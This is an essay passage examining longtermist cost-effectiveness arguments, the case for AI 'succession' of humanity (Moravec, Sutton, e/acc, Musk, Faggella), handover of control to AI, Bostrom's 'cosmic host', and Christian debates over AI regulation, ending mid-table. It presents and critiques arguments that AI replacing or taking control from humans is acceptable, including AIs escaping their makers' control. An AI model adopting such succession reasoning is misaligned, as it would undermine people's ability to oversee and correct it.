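The Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), tried to make the argument depend less on utilitarianism and space travel. They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is nearly the best overall is also nearly the best for the far future (roughly, everything more than a century away) and does most of its good there. They also claim that when the stakes are this high, people ought to choose one of these options if doing so requires little personal sacrifice and violates nobody's rights.

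They illustrate the claim with AI. Suppose that a billion dollars spent on AI safety would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe by one in 100,000. If the future would otherwise contain 10<sup>24</sup> people, their main estimate, each hundred dollars does as much good on average as saving a trillion lives. On their most restrictive estimate, 10<sup>14</sup> people, each hundred dollars still does as much good as saving a hundred lives. A charity that distributes malaria nets needs a few thousand dollars to save one life.

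Greaves and MacAskill also look beyond extinction. If a powerful AI or a world government could fix its values in place for millions of years, then influencing those values would improve the lives of people who were going to exist anyway. This gives a reason to care about the far future even to readers who see no loss in people never being born. Donors who can't find anything useful to fund could pay for research into what would help, or save their money for later. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge weak points in the cost-effectiveness figures, our ignorance of remote effects, and the reliance on small probabilities. The small probabilities matter a good deal, because in their example a hundred dollars buys a one-in-a-trillion reduction in risk.

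### AI as the largest risk and the way past the others

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. He put the chance of one from AI whose aims conflict with ours at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in thirty, and from all natural risks together at one in ten thousand. These are his own judgments, and he doesn't present them as measurements. But anyone who accepts them and Bostrom's premises will think AI is the most important problem in the world.

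In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom presented AI as a way to achieve a vast future as well as a threat to it. A machine far more capable than us could design the spacecraft and computers that "Astronomical Waste" assumes, and could help to prevent pandemics and wars. He estimated that the part of the universe it could reach could support at least 10<sup>58</sup> simulated human lives.

This second role weakens the case for waiting. The figure of ten million years holds only if civilization is safe from everything else while it waits. Suppose that other dangers carry an annual risk *r*, and that a safe superintelligence would end them. A delay of *d* years adds a risk of about *rd*, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces AI risk by more than *rd*. Ord's figures imply a risk of about one in fifteen from all the other dangers over the century, or 0.07% a year. At that rate, reducing AI risk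 by one percentage point justifies a delay of about fifteen years. Bostrom acknowledged the problem in *Superintelligence*, where he distinguished the risk of taking a dangerous step from the risk that builds up while we remain in a dangerous state. Fifteen years is still a long time in AI development, but people who invoke "Astronomical Waste" to show that almost any pause is worthwhile have left out the other risks.

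### The premises without the religion

Estimates of the energy in the stars would be the same if nobody had ever believed in a creator or a last judgment. The idea that a mind could leave its body might seem stranger to people who had never heard of a soul. But it has secular support, since the brain replaces much of its material while the person goes on thinking.

The equal value of future lives is harder to judge. Sidgwick resigned his college fellowship in 1869 because he could no longer affirm the doctrines of the Church of England, and he defended impartiality as a self-evident truth. Still, he described it as what we see from "the point of view of the Universe", and a critic may suspect that this is God's point of view with God removed. People from an unreligious culture might find the principle less obvious, but they could still reach it by asking why date of birth should matter when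 place of birth does not. The rule of adding up happiness owes more to utilitarians than to the churches, which have told people to love their neighbours but not to maximise how many people there are.

Religion's largest contribution to the argument is probably the word "waste", which implies that stars are for something. Thomas Wright believed that God had made the heavens to be full of life, and Bernal and Bostrom describe an empty sky as if it had failed to serve a purpose. Without that religious background, a lifeless galaxy would not seem wasted. The argument would survive, because it would still be good if happy people lived there, but fewer people might feel that humanity exists to fill the universe.

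The premise that people can change the outcome would become stronger. Teilhard was sure that humanity could not fail. A believer who trusts God to prevent our extinction has little reason to guard against it, while an atheist can't count on anyone to intervene.

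## AI as humanity's successor

Bostrom's totals in "Astronomical Waste" are the same whether the minds he counts are human or not. Other writers, some well before him, have argued that the purpose of AI is to carry intelligence onward, with or without us. They see succession, in which AI replaces humanity as the leading form of intelligence, as acceptable or even as the purpose of our species. They disagree about whether people would die out, merge with the machines or live on in their care.

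### Mind children and artilects

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the idea its best-known form in *Mind Children* (1988). He drew on the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were clay crystals. On this theory, carbon compounds began as aids to the clay, then became able to copy themselves and no longer needed it. Moravec thought machines would likewise stop needing us. People once kept nearly all their culture in their brains, but more and more of it now sits in books and computers. He argued that once machines can maintain and improve themselves, culture will be able to continue without human bodies.

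Moravec estimated when this would happen by working out how much computing it takes to do the job of a human retina, scaling the figure up to a whole brain, and extending the trend in computer prices. He concluded that a ten-million-dollar supercomputer would match the brain by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. He called the machines our children because they would inherit our culture. He expected them to work for us for a time, then leave to seek their fortunes while we, their elderly parents, faded away. People who wanted to go with them could have a robot surgeon copy their brains into a computer, layer by layer, while they were awake.

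Unlike children, whose parents would grow old and die anyway, machines that took over the Earth could displace people who would otherwise have lived and had children of their own.

In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who tried to build artificial brains, predicted that people would split over whether to build godlike machines, which he called artilects. The "Cosmists" would build them, believing that the survival of one species on one small planet matters little beside the creation of something so much greater, while the "Terrans" would refuse to take the risk. He expected a war between them late this century that would kill billions, because the Terrans would have to strike before the machines grew too strong. De Garis leaned toward the Cosmists and presented their view as a religion compatible with science, but he admitted that the artilects might care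 no more about us than we do about mosquitoes. Unlike many later supporters of succession, he treated building them as a choice that people could refuse.

### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps that succession, either to AI or to people augmented by it, is inevitable. First, nobody governs humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works. Third, they won't stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time.

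The first step of Sutton's argument shows that AI would be hard to stop, but countries have phased out most ozone-destroying chemicals without a world government. AI is a harder case because the rewards for cheating are much greater. What humans have done to other animals supports the fourth step. Within human societies, though, the cleverest people seldom hold the most power, and a capable agent can use its abilities on someone else's behalf, as a lawyer does. Sutton's conclusion also covers augmented humans, so it could come true without machines replacing anybody.

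Sutton then encouraged people to feel good about succession. He suggested setting aside being human and taking "the point of view of the universe". From there he saw four great stages, in which dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and living things design new minds. Plants and animals copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers will understand the minds they build and be able to change them quickly. Sidgwick had used almost the same phrase to mean that everyone's happiness counts equally. Sutton's stages leave out happiness, and a later stage isn't better merely because it comes later. For example, astronomers expect all the stars to burn out eventually, but nobody thinks we should try to make that happen sooner.

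Patel accepted all four steps but did not find them reassuring. He said that the Nazis were human too, but nobody would want to hand the future to a generation of them, and that a Russian who wanted change in the 1900s would still have had reason to ask what the Bolsheviks planned. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over the world as it is, that humanity's record is poor, and that we should not feel entitled to the future just because we were here first. Patel suggested giving AI good values, as parents try to do for their children. Sutton doubted that there are universal values, but agreed that change should be voluntary. This is a large concession, because a voluntary succession would need the agreement of the people being replaced.

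Sutton also said that we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring. Yet in the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he predicts that future systems will learn mainly from their own experience instead of human data. Such systems would inherit far less from us than the machines Moravec called our children.

### From "will" to "should"

Put together, the case for succession runs roughly as follows.

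1. Intelligence tends to grow.
2. Machines will surpass us and gain power.
3. What matters is intelligence or consciousness, and not the species that has it.
4. So we should not resist.

The first premise treats a trend as inevitable. Brains did get larger in the line that led to us, but most living things have no brain at all, and Neanderthals, whose brains were about as large as ours, died out. The second premise looks much stronger than it did in 1988. Both premises, however, are claims about what will happen, and only the third is about what is good. To reach the conclusion, a supporter also has to show that the successors would have what matters, and that people would lose more by resisting than they would protect.

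Sutton skips this part. In the same abstract he writes that AI can be seen as the inevitable next big step for the universe, "in which case it should be embraced" with courage and pride. Inevitability can be a reason not to waste effort fighting something, but it isn't a reason to be proud of it or to bring it forward. Everyone will die, but doctors still try to help people live to ninety instead of dying at forty. Even if machines eventually take over, it matters a great deal when they do so, what they are like and what happens to the people alive at the time.

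### The appeal to thermodynamics

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022 and favours building AI as fast as possible. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote as "Beff Jezos". The movement's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published in his newsletter, base the case for succession on the work of the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that matter supplied with energy from outside can rearrange itself to capture and use up more of it. The *Notes* conclude from this that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter turns more usable energy into entropy. E/acc regards life, intelligence and capitalism as ways of doing this. It aims to follow the "will of the universe" by speeding them up, and has "no particular allegiance" to biological life.

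The *Notes* cite a theorem that compares a process with the same process run backwards. If the process produces entropy Δ*S*, then

*P*(forward) / *P*(backward) = e<sup>Δ*S*/*k*</sup>,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Breaking an egg produces entropy, so eggs break far more often than broken ones reassemble. But the theorem doesn't compare one future with another. A world run by machines and a world run by people would both produce plenty of entropy, and the equation can't tell us which to expect.

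Entropy is also a strange goal. A star produces vast amounts of it without anyone present. Dyson's far-future creatures, which think slowly and hibernate to conserve fuel, would fail by this standard even though they might live forever. The *Notes* avoid the problem by changing the goal. They first describe life as converting energy into entropy, but when they reach the will of the universe, they describe civilizations as converting energy into "utility". People want utility, but nothing in thermodynamics favours it. A reader made a similar point in a comment below the *Notes*, imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will return useful nutrients to the soil.

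The phrase "will of the universe" sounds like providence without God, and the *Notes* also use the word "faith" about the process of adaptation. But they cite physicists and the philosopher Nick Land, and no theologians. The evidence supports reoccupation at most, meaning that some supporters of succession now use physics to answer a question religion used to answer, which is what people are for. Geraci and Robinson go further, arguing that engineers who promote a transcendent future of uploaded minds are doing "religious work".

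### The bootloader and the sentient sun

In 2014 Elon Musk tweeted that he hoped we were not merely the biological bootloader for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. *The Silicon Man* (Arena Magazine, 2026), Ginevra Davis's essay on the meaning of life, opens with this tweet. Davis embraces what Musk had feared and proposes that "man evolved to mine the silicon" (quoted in Teslo, *Handing over humanity*, 2026).

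Musk's position has become less clear. At Davos in January 2026, he called humanity a tiny candle of consciousness that could easily go out (Condon and O'Brien, 2026). The next month SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI, his AI company. He described their joint mission as scaling up to "make a sentient sun to understand the Universe" and carry "the light of consciousness to the stars" (Gerut, 2026). The immediate plan was to put data centres in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant, and he said this would help pay for a civilization on Mars.

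In October Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026) recounts in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace us, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. The post doesn't mention human extinction, and a civilization on Mars would presumably include people. Musk still has concerns about AI safety, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026). But a bootloader has no further role once the main system is running, and Musk didn't say what people would do.

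### A successor that feels nothing

Suppose that machines replace us, settle the galaxy and solve every problem in science, but have no conscious experience. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared a world like this to a Disneyland without children. If intelligence is what matters, nothing has gone wrong in this world. Sutton defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and a machine could have that without feeling pleasure, pain or curiosity. Few people who picture this future clearly would think it worth the loss of everyone alive.

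If consciousness is what matters, the case for succession depends on whether the machines would be conscious. The *Notes* dismiss the possibility that they wouldn't be in one sentence, saying that "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. That would be true only if consciousness helped a machine do something it couldn't do otherwise, and the *Notes* merely posit that enough intelligence produces consciousness. If zombies could do the same work with fewer resources, competition would favour them. Philosophers disagree about whether the right kind of computation is enough for experience. Asking the machines wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because a system trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any.

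TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* covers the idea of a "worthy successor" put forward by Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research firm Emerj. He means an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. He wants it to be conscious and to keep developing new powers and new kinds of value. People have a reason to wait because a machine might fail to meet these conditions.

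Suppose there is an even chance that the machines we could build now would feel nothing, and that research could show us how to build ones that feel. If other dangers carry a risk of 0.07% a year, the figure that follows from Ord's estimates, it would be worth delaying the handover to machines for up to about a thousand years. These inputs are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a wide margin to favour hurrying. The ability to feel would not be enough to make machines good successors, since they could be miserable.

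### Beyond our own species

The best defence of succession starts from the philosopher Peter Singer's argument in *Animal Liberation* (1975), which many opponents of succession accept, that discounting suffering because of the sufferer's species is a prejudice like racism. By the same reasoning, it would be hard to justify ignoring the interests of a future AI that loved its friends and enjoyed music because it was made of silicon. Our distant ancestors were not human either, and as the *Notes* point out, we wouldn't exist if every species before us had managed to prevent successors. When asked in an interview about AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton replied that there isn't "anything sacred about human DNA" (quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*).

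The charge of bias is a good argument for including machines in our moral concern, but it doesn't justify removing people from it. Singer wanted to protect animals from more intelligent beings. If greater intelligence gave machines a right to displace us, it would also give us a right to wipe out chimpanzees, and clever people a right to displace everyone else. Tsiolkovsky reasoned in much this way when he called for the elimination of people he considered inferior. People who fear extinction are usually worried about their children and several billion others who have not agreed to die, rather than about human DNA.

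That last objection doesn't require any view about the far future. Killing people to make room for a successor would be wrong even if the successor were wiser and happier than we are. Supporters of a gentler succession, in which people have fewer children, can escape this objection, but they would still have to explain why the machines couldn't leave us one planet out of so many.

Longtermists can't simply reply that the future must belong to our species, since many of them count simulated people and expect to need them. Ord promises that trillions of years lie ahead of us, but The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* points out that the word "us" is a problem, because bodies that need food and air can't reach other galaxies. Longtermists' disagreement is mostly about which successors would be good. In a 2009 essay, "Value is Fragile", Yudkowsky argued that a mind lacking just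 one human trait, such as boredom, could fill the universe with repetitions of a single best moment. He insisted that our descendants keep enough of what we care about, but not that they look human. Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then take as long as it needs to decide what future it wants. People could still choose succession after that, but they couldn't reverse their own extinction.

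Torres (2026) criticizes both camps and thinks they share a single goal, but acknowledges in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that many who want posthumans reject succession by AI, because they want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves. This leaves open what happens to people who don't want to be transformed, since a secular posthumanist can't share Teilhard's trust that those people's souls are safe.

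Other people hope that humanity will survive but would give up control to AI. Teslo calls this "handover" and quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's once he was satisfied that it was fully aligned. Connor Williams (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that Teslo puts support for handover at 30–40% of the AI safety community. This is a rough impression, since Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has denied that he or the company supports handover, but Williams doubts him because of other things Amodei and his colleagues have written. Handover would not require anyone to die, but people could not take back control if they had misjudged the AI.

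### Bostrom's cosmic host

Most arguments about succession consider only people and their machines. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, asks how an AI should behave toward beings more powerful than both. He calls whoever has the most influence over all of existence the "cosmic host". It might consist of civilizations that span galaxies, the programmers of a simulation we live in, other superintelligences, or one or more gods.

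Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, because it could exist in several independent ways. We might live in a simulation, in which case somebody is running it. The universe may be infinite, in which case it would contain infinitely many advanced civilizations. Some physical theories imply other universes. God might exist. Even if none of this is true, we might build the first member of the host ourselves.

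The host may have norms. Bostrom compares us to a guest who follows the house rules even when they seem odd, or a train passenger who leaves the window open because everyone else in the compartment wants it open. If the host understands morality better than we do, we have another reason to defer to it. Bostrom concludes that we should build AI to be a "good cosmic citizen", cooperative and modest in its demands, and that it may be arrogant to insist that human values prevail no matter what.

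It is harder to see how distant beings could influence us. Bostrom suggests that two civilizations that can never meet might still care about what happens in each other's regions. If each can predict how the other reasons, each can base its actions on what it expects the other to do. An AI far more intelligent than we are could take part in such an arrangement, so the host may want us to build one. Bostrom tentatively infers that the host would dislike delays that make us more likely never to build it. He worries less about one developer pausing for six months to check its safety work than about a worldwide ban of the same length, because the ban might stay in place after it was no longer needed.

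The existence of a host is the easier part to believe, because an infinite universe would contain countless advanced civilizations. It doesn't follow that they agree on anything or care what we do, and their wishes might be unwelcome. Bostrom considers that most members of the host might be AIs that escaped their makers' control. If such AIs tend to end up with the same goal, they might prefer ours to escape too. Elsewhere he suggests that the host might want us to succeed in aligning AI, because human goals are easier to satisfy with limited resources. Premises that can support such different instructions give an engineer very little to act on.

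The paper is theological in its questions and some of its comparisons. Bostrom counts supernatural beings among the possible members of the host. He likens a host that declines to interfere to a God who leaves room for free will, and mentions the belief that God shapes the fate of souls more directly after death. By the standard of the four grades, this is documented use of theological ideas, but only as illustrations, since the argument from simulations and an infinite universe would work without them. The host need not be good, need not have created us, and makes no promise to save anyone. Bostrom also lacks the scriptures and centuries of argument that believers can consult about what God wants, so he has to infer the host's wishes from what powerful agents might be expected to prefer.

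## Openly religious judgments on AI: Peter Thiel and Pope Leo XIV

Bostrom used theology only for illustration, but Peter Thiel and Pope Leo XIV reason about AI as Christians. They disagree about what governments should do. Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, thinks worldwide control of AI would prepare the way for the Antichrist, the enemy of Christ whom Christians have traditionally expected near the end of history. Leo, who became pope in 2025, thinks the world urgently needs international institutions to supervise AI.

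### Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist

Thiel gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September and October 2025. The leaked recordings contain a long warning against a one-world state, according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025). He took the lectures to Paris and Rome in early 2026 and to Nashville that autumn, as Tuddenham reports in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (2026).

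The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Armageddon, the last battle in the Book of Revelation.
2. Frightened people will want someone to prevent it.
3. Banning a dangerous technology in one country achieves little if another country develops it, so control has to be worldwide.
4. An authority strong enough to stop science everywhere would be a world state, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee.
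5. Such a state is what the Antichrist needs in order to rule.

Thiel said that people in earlier centuries might have pictured the Antichrist as a mad scientist. He now expects a kindly administrator who promises safety, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*. Thiel calls climate activists and AI safety researchers the Antichrist's "legionnaires", and his examples include Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute he once helped fund. He thinks they are building the treaties and regulatory bodies that a tyrant could later take over, though he doesn't accuse them of knowingly serving evil. In Nashville he added that effective altruism, the movement where longtermism developed, had "brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI".

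It is hard to tell how literally Thiel means all this. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, he agreed with the host's summary that he thinks the prophecy remains "valid or at least useful". He also said that Nero, and perhaps Napoleon, was a "type" of the Antichrist, meaning a forerunner who seeks to rule the world. Thiel had still not presented the promised Antichrist after some six hours of lectures in Nashville, as Motycka complained in *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*.

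People can fear a permanent world tyranny without being Christians. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes such a tyranny. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), he argued that if science ever makes it easy for a few people to destroy civilization, preventing this might require extremely intrusive policing and effective global governance. He acknowledged that such powers would be dangerous too.

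The fourth step is the weakest. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, international inspectors visit nuclear plants in most of the world, but the countries that signed it still govern themselves. North Korea withdrew in 2003 and later tested a bomb, which was a failure of arms control but also shows how far a treaty can be from a world state. Thiel could answer that an AI treaty would have to be stricter, because copied software is easier to hide than a uranium plant. He would then need to compare the danger of such a treaty with the danger of having none, and calling its supporters legionnaires doesn't help with that.

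Some of those supporters now run AI companies. Tuddenham notes that in September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call.

### Paul, Revelation and the restrainer

The word "antichrist" appears in the Bible only in the First and Second Letters of John. The letters state that many antichrists have already come, and identify them by their denial that Jesus is the Christ. Later Christians merged this figure with others. Thiel and Sam Wolfe follow that tradition in *Voyages to the End of the World*, published in the religious journal First Things. They connect the Antichrist with a king in the Book of Daniel who subdues ten other kings, with Paul's "man of sin", and with the beast that rises from the sea in Revelation 13. In that chapter the beast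 has authority over every nation, and nobody can buy or sell without its mark.

Thiel and Wolfe also say that, for Paul, the words "Peace and safety!" herald the Antichrist. But the passage they come from, in Paul's First Letter to the Thessalonians, doesn't mention the Antichrist. Paul warns there that the day of the Lord will come like a thief in the night, while people are telling one another that they are safe. Yudkowsky tells people that they are in terrible danger, so the verse fits Thiel's imagined ruler, who promises safety, much better than the people Thiel calls legionnaires.

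The Second Letter to the Thessalonians says that the man of sin has not yet appeared because something is holding him back, and that he will be revealed once it is out of the way. The Greek word for this restrainer is *katechon*. The letter doesn't identify it, and Augustine admitted that he did not know what Paul meant. Tertullian wrote around the year 200 that Christians prayed for the Roman Empire because it delayed the horrors of the end.

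The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, revived the idea in the twentieth century. In a 1950 review of Löwith's *Meaning in History*, he asked how a Christian who expects the world to end could still care about politics. He answered that Christians could support whatever power was holding back the end. Schmitt also dreaded a single world state, because he thought politics required opposing groups. According to Farrow's *Corrupting the Katechon*, the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver, a critic of Schmitt, introduced Thiel to Schmitt's ideas decades ago, and Thiel has been interested in them since.

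The idea of the restrainer is an awkward guide to policy. In the letter, Christ returns to destroy the man of sin, so delaying the man of sin also delays Christ's return. A power strong enough to hold off a world tyrant might also become one. Thiel recognises this second problem, and the Guardian quoted him in 2025 calling America the natural candidate for both the restrainer and the Antichrist.

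### Girard and Solovyov

Thiel's other great influence is René Girard, who taught him at Stanford. Girard thought that people learn what to want by copying each other, which makes them rivals for the same things. When the rivalry threatens to tear a community apart, its members unite against a scapegoat, and killing the victim brings peace for a while. Girard argued that because the Gospels tell the story from the side of an innocent victim, scapegoating gradually loses its power to restore order in societies that have absorbed them. Rivals in his time had nuclear weapons, and he feared that nothing would be left to stop their violence from escalating.

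Thiel takes from Girard the idea that human violence could cause an apocalypse without any help from God. Girard's work also supports Thiel's worry about economic stagnation, since people competing for a fixed stock of goods have more to fight over. Girard also described a benevolent Antichrist, who claims to bring the peace and tolerance that Christianity promised and never delivered. But Girard's influence on Thiel's theology need not extend to his politics. In Salmagundi's *From Philosophy to Power*, a former student of Girard's is unconvinced by critics who suggest that Girard's work led to Thiel's right-wing views.

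Thiel and Wolfe's second essay, "The Pope and the Antichrist" (July 2026), relies heavily on *A Short Story of the Antichrist* (1900) by Vladimir Solovyov, a Russian philosopher who had once called Fedorov his teacher. Solovyov's Antichrist is a gifted humanitarian who wins the world's gratitude. He summons the churches to a council and offers each what it has always wanted, and most of the delegates accept. Then an Orthodox elder asks him what he believes about Christ, and he can't answer. Solovyov's test, like the one in the letters of John, concerns faith, so it gives no reason to think that somebody who wants safety audits of AI companies sides with the Antichrist.

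### What other Christians object to

Yuin Labs' *Termites* reports that the Jesuit theologian Antonio Spadaro complained that Thiel turns the Gospel into a tool for geopolitical analysis and treats every attempt to regulate AI as preparation for the Antichrist's reign. Lichtenberg argues that once a policy is attributed to the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether it is well designed. He also observes that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel's businesses, though he doesn't accuse Thiel of insincerity. The resemblance is a reason to check the argument carefully, but a warning about world government could be sound even if it came from someone who would profit from it.

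Another problem is that Christians easily find candidates for the Antichrist. Thiel and Wolfe list earlier suspects, including Muhammad, Peter the Great, Napoleon, Franklin D. Roosevelt and various popes. *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* (Smiley 2026), an analysis for Baptist News Global, treats Thiel himself as a candidate because of his extreme wealth, his political influence and his technology, which helps the state watch its citizens. Thiel and Wolfe's first essay unintentionally gives that suggestion some support. They read Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626) as a coded story in which the Antichrist runs a scientific institute, and they doubt that any nation could conquer the planet without advanced technology. If they are right, a company that builds surveillance systems may help a future tyrant as much as an activist who asks for a treaty does.

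Some conservative Christians are more sympathetic to Thiel. In *AI, the Antichrist, and the Battle for Authority in the Digital Age* (The Washington Stand, 2026), a commentator declined to side with the people protesting against him in Rome but criticized some of his views.

Thiel also claims support from Pope Benedict XVI, but the Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) says he misunderstands Benedict. Benedict offers him little support on world government, at least. In his encyclical *Caritas in Veritate* (2009), Benedict called for a "true world political authority" to deal with disarmament, food security and the environment, though he wanted law to limit it and local bodies to keep their own powers.

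### Salvation by technology in Catholic teaching

Benedict had written about Bacon too, arguing in *Spe Salvi* (2007) that after Bacon, people began to expect from science the redemption they had once expected from Christ. This is close to Löwith's thesis. Benedict valued science, but wrote that "man is redeemed by love". He also thought that endless life of the kind we have now would be more of a curse than a gift, and that Christians hope for a different kind of life. A transhumanist could reply that anyone who tired of a very long life would be free to end it, and that most people who die at seventy haven't tired of theirs.

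The Church's objection to remaking human beings goes further. *Communion and Stewardship* (2004), by its International Theological Commission, calls it "unthinkable" to use genetic modification to produce a superhuman being with essentially new spiritual faculties, because humans do not make the soul and so cannot engineer a better one. This argument will not persuade anyone who thinks the mind is brain activity.

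The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* (1992), which Benedict helped to prepare as a cardinal, says the Antichrist's deception begins whenever people claim to fulfil within history a hope that only God can fulfil beyond it. By that standard, the deception is more likely to come from people who promise to abolish death with machines. This warning resembles Blumenberg's fear of final goals within history, although Blumenberg reached his view without theology.

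In January 2025, under Pope Francis, the Vatican's offices for doctrine and culture applied similar ideas to AI in a note called *Antiqua et Nova*. The note distinguishes human intelligence, which belongs to a whole person with a body and relationships, from a machine's ability to perform tasks. It warns that people who have lost touch with God may look to AI for meaning, and that this would be idolatry. It adds that AI at least seems to speak, unlike the idols in the Psalms, which have mouths but cannot, and it cites Revelation 13, in which an image of the beast is made to talk. Thiel and Wolfe cite the same chapter for the Antichrist. *Antiqua et Nova* also takes seriously researchers' fears that autonomous weapons could threaten humanity's survival.

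### Leo XIV on responsibility

Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV 2026), is about how to safeguard the human person in the time of AI. He dated it 15 May, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, which defended workers in the industrial age. On 30 October he drew five points from *Magnifica Humanitas* in an address to a meeting of AI scientists and other experts, which the Vatican published as *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV 2026).

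He began by denying that AI's future is predetermined. People make the technology, so they are responsible for guiding it, changing it and sometimes refusing it. He said that those who see only a race to win risk looking at the finishing line and forgetting whoever falls behind. He would prefer a reliable system that serves people to an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can foresee or control. Sutton, by contrast, thinks succession is inevitable and asks people to welcome it.

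Leo's second point was that machines are tools and not persons. He quoted the encyclical's statement that AI systems have no experiences or bodies and feel neither joy nor pain. He asserted this without arguing for it, although philosophers disagree about whether machines could be conscious.

He also objected to giving AI systems rights or legal personhood on practical grounds, because it could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm to deal with a faceless entity. This is a good argument against letting a company blame its software, but a weaker one against protecting a machine that could suffer, because the law can protect dogs from cruelty and still hold their owners liable for bites.

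Leo also said that decisions about life, liberty and the use of force must stay under effective human control, and he encouraged governments to move toward a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He said the benefits of AI should reach those who need them most. In his view, we already know many of the right ethical principles but lack the institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear ways to hold people accountable.

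According to Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel's antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*, Thiel had already told an audience at the Aspen Ideas Festival in July that Leo was indirectly working for the Chinese Communists, because regulation would slow America down. In Nashville he said the pope was using AI to distract people from the Church's sexual abuse scandals. The point about China is a policy argument that an atheist could also make. It is strongest against rules that bind only one side, which is one reason to want the international institutions that Thiel fears.

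### Mormon transhumanists and a Thomist case against extinction

Members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, which also promotes Fedorov's work, read scripture as encouragement to enhance human beings. They hold that science and technology are "among the means ordained of God" for achieving immortality and resurrection. Latter-day Saint teaching accommodates this view more easily than Catholic teaching does, because it holds that God has a physical body, that spirit is a fine kind of matter, and that human beings can become like God. The association is independent of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and does not speak for it.

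Lincoln Cannon, one of the association's founders, calls his argument the New God Argument. He begins by trusting that humanity will survive long enough to become superhuman. He argues that beings with enormous destructive power would probably destroy themselves unless they were also compassionate, so superhumans are probably kinder than we are. If superhumans create many worlds like ours, we are more likely to live in a created world than in the original one. Compassionate superhumans therefore probably created us, and Cannon thinks they deserve the name of God.

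The last part resembles Bostrom's argument that we may live in a simulation. The part about compassion is weaker, since the United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war partly because each feared the other. The amount of suffering in this world also counts against a compassionate creator, an objection that older kinds of theism face too.

Other Christians have asked whether longtermists are right about extinction. In "Human Extinction from a Thomist Perspective" (2021), the philosopher Stefan Riedener used the ethics of Thomas Aquinas to argue that driving ourselves extinct would be a grave wrong. A Thomist can reach this conclusion by asking what people owe to God, to one another and to the rest of creation, without adding up future lives. This argument supports work to prevent extinction, but not Bostrom's claim that such work should come before nearly everything else.

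A believer might still object that the survival of humanity is up to God. A writer for the Christian website Seen & Unseen criticises Thiel for sounding as if he thinks humans alone can save the world. But parents who trust God to protect their children still fasten the children's seat belts, and a Christian can likewise trust God with humanity's survival and work on pandemic prevention.

Christians have drawn on the same scriptures to oppose AI regulation, to demand it, and to endorse human enhancement. They differ partly over doctrine, such as whether God or humans will raise the dead. They also differ over facts the Bible doesn't settle, such as whether an international regulator would stay within its limits. Knowing that someone's view of AI has a religious origin is therefore not enough to predict which policies they support.

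Thiel's own writing supports this. In his 2015 essay "Against Edenism", which the Public Intellectuals Project's *Godly Capitalism and The Movement to Order* quotes at length, he wrote that people "can and will" master chaos and nature, and found the beginning of that movement in Genesis. Ten years later he was lecturing on the Antichrist. He opposed regulation in both periods, and had argued against it on political and economic grounds since the 1990s.

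## Whether these visions form one tradition

Many of the people who write about AI and the destiny of the universe know one another or have read the same books, but they hope for very different futures. Thiel, for example, helped fund Yudkowsky's institute and later called Yudkowsky a legionnaire of the Antichrist. The table compares the main visions.

| | Who or what saves | Who is included | Certain or conditional | Dated? | What AI is for | Link to religion |
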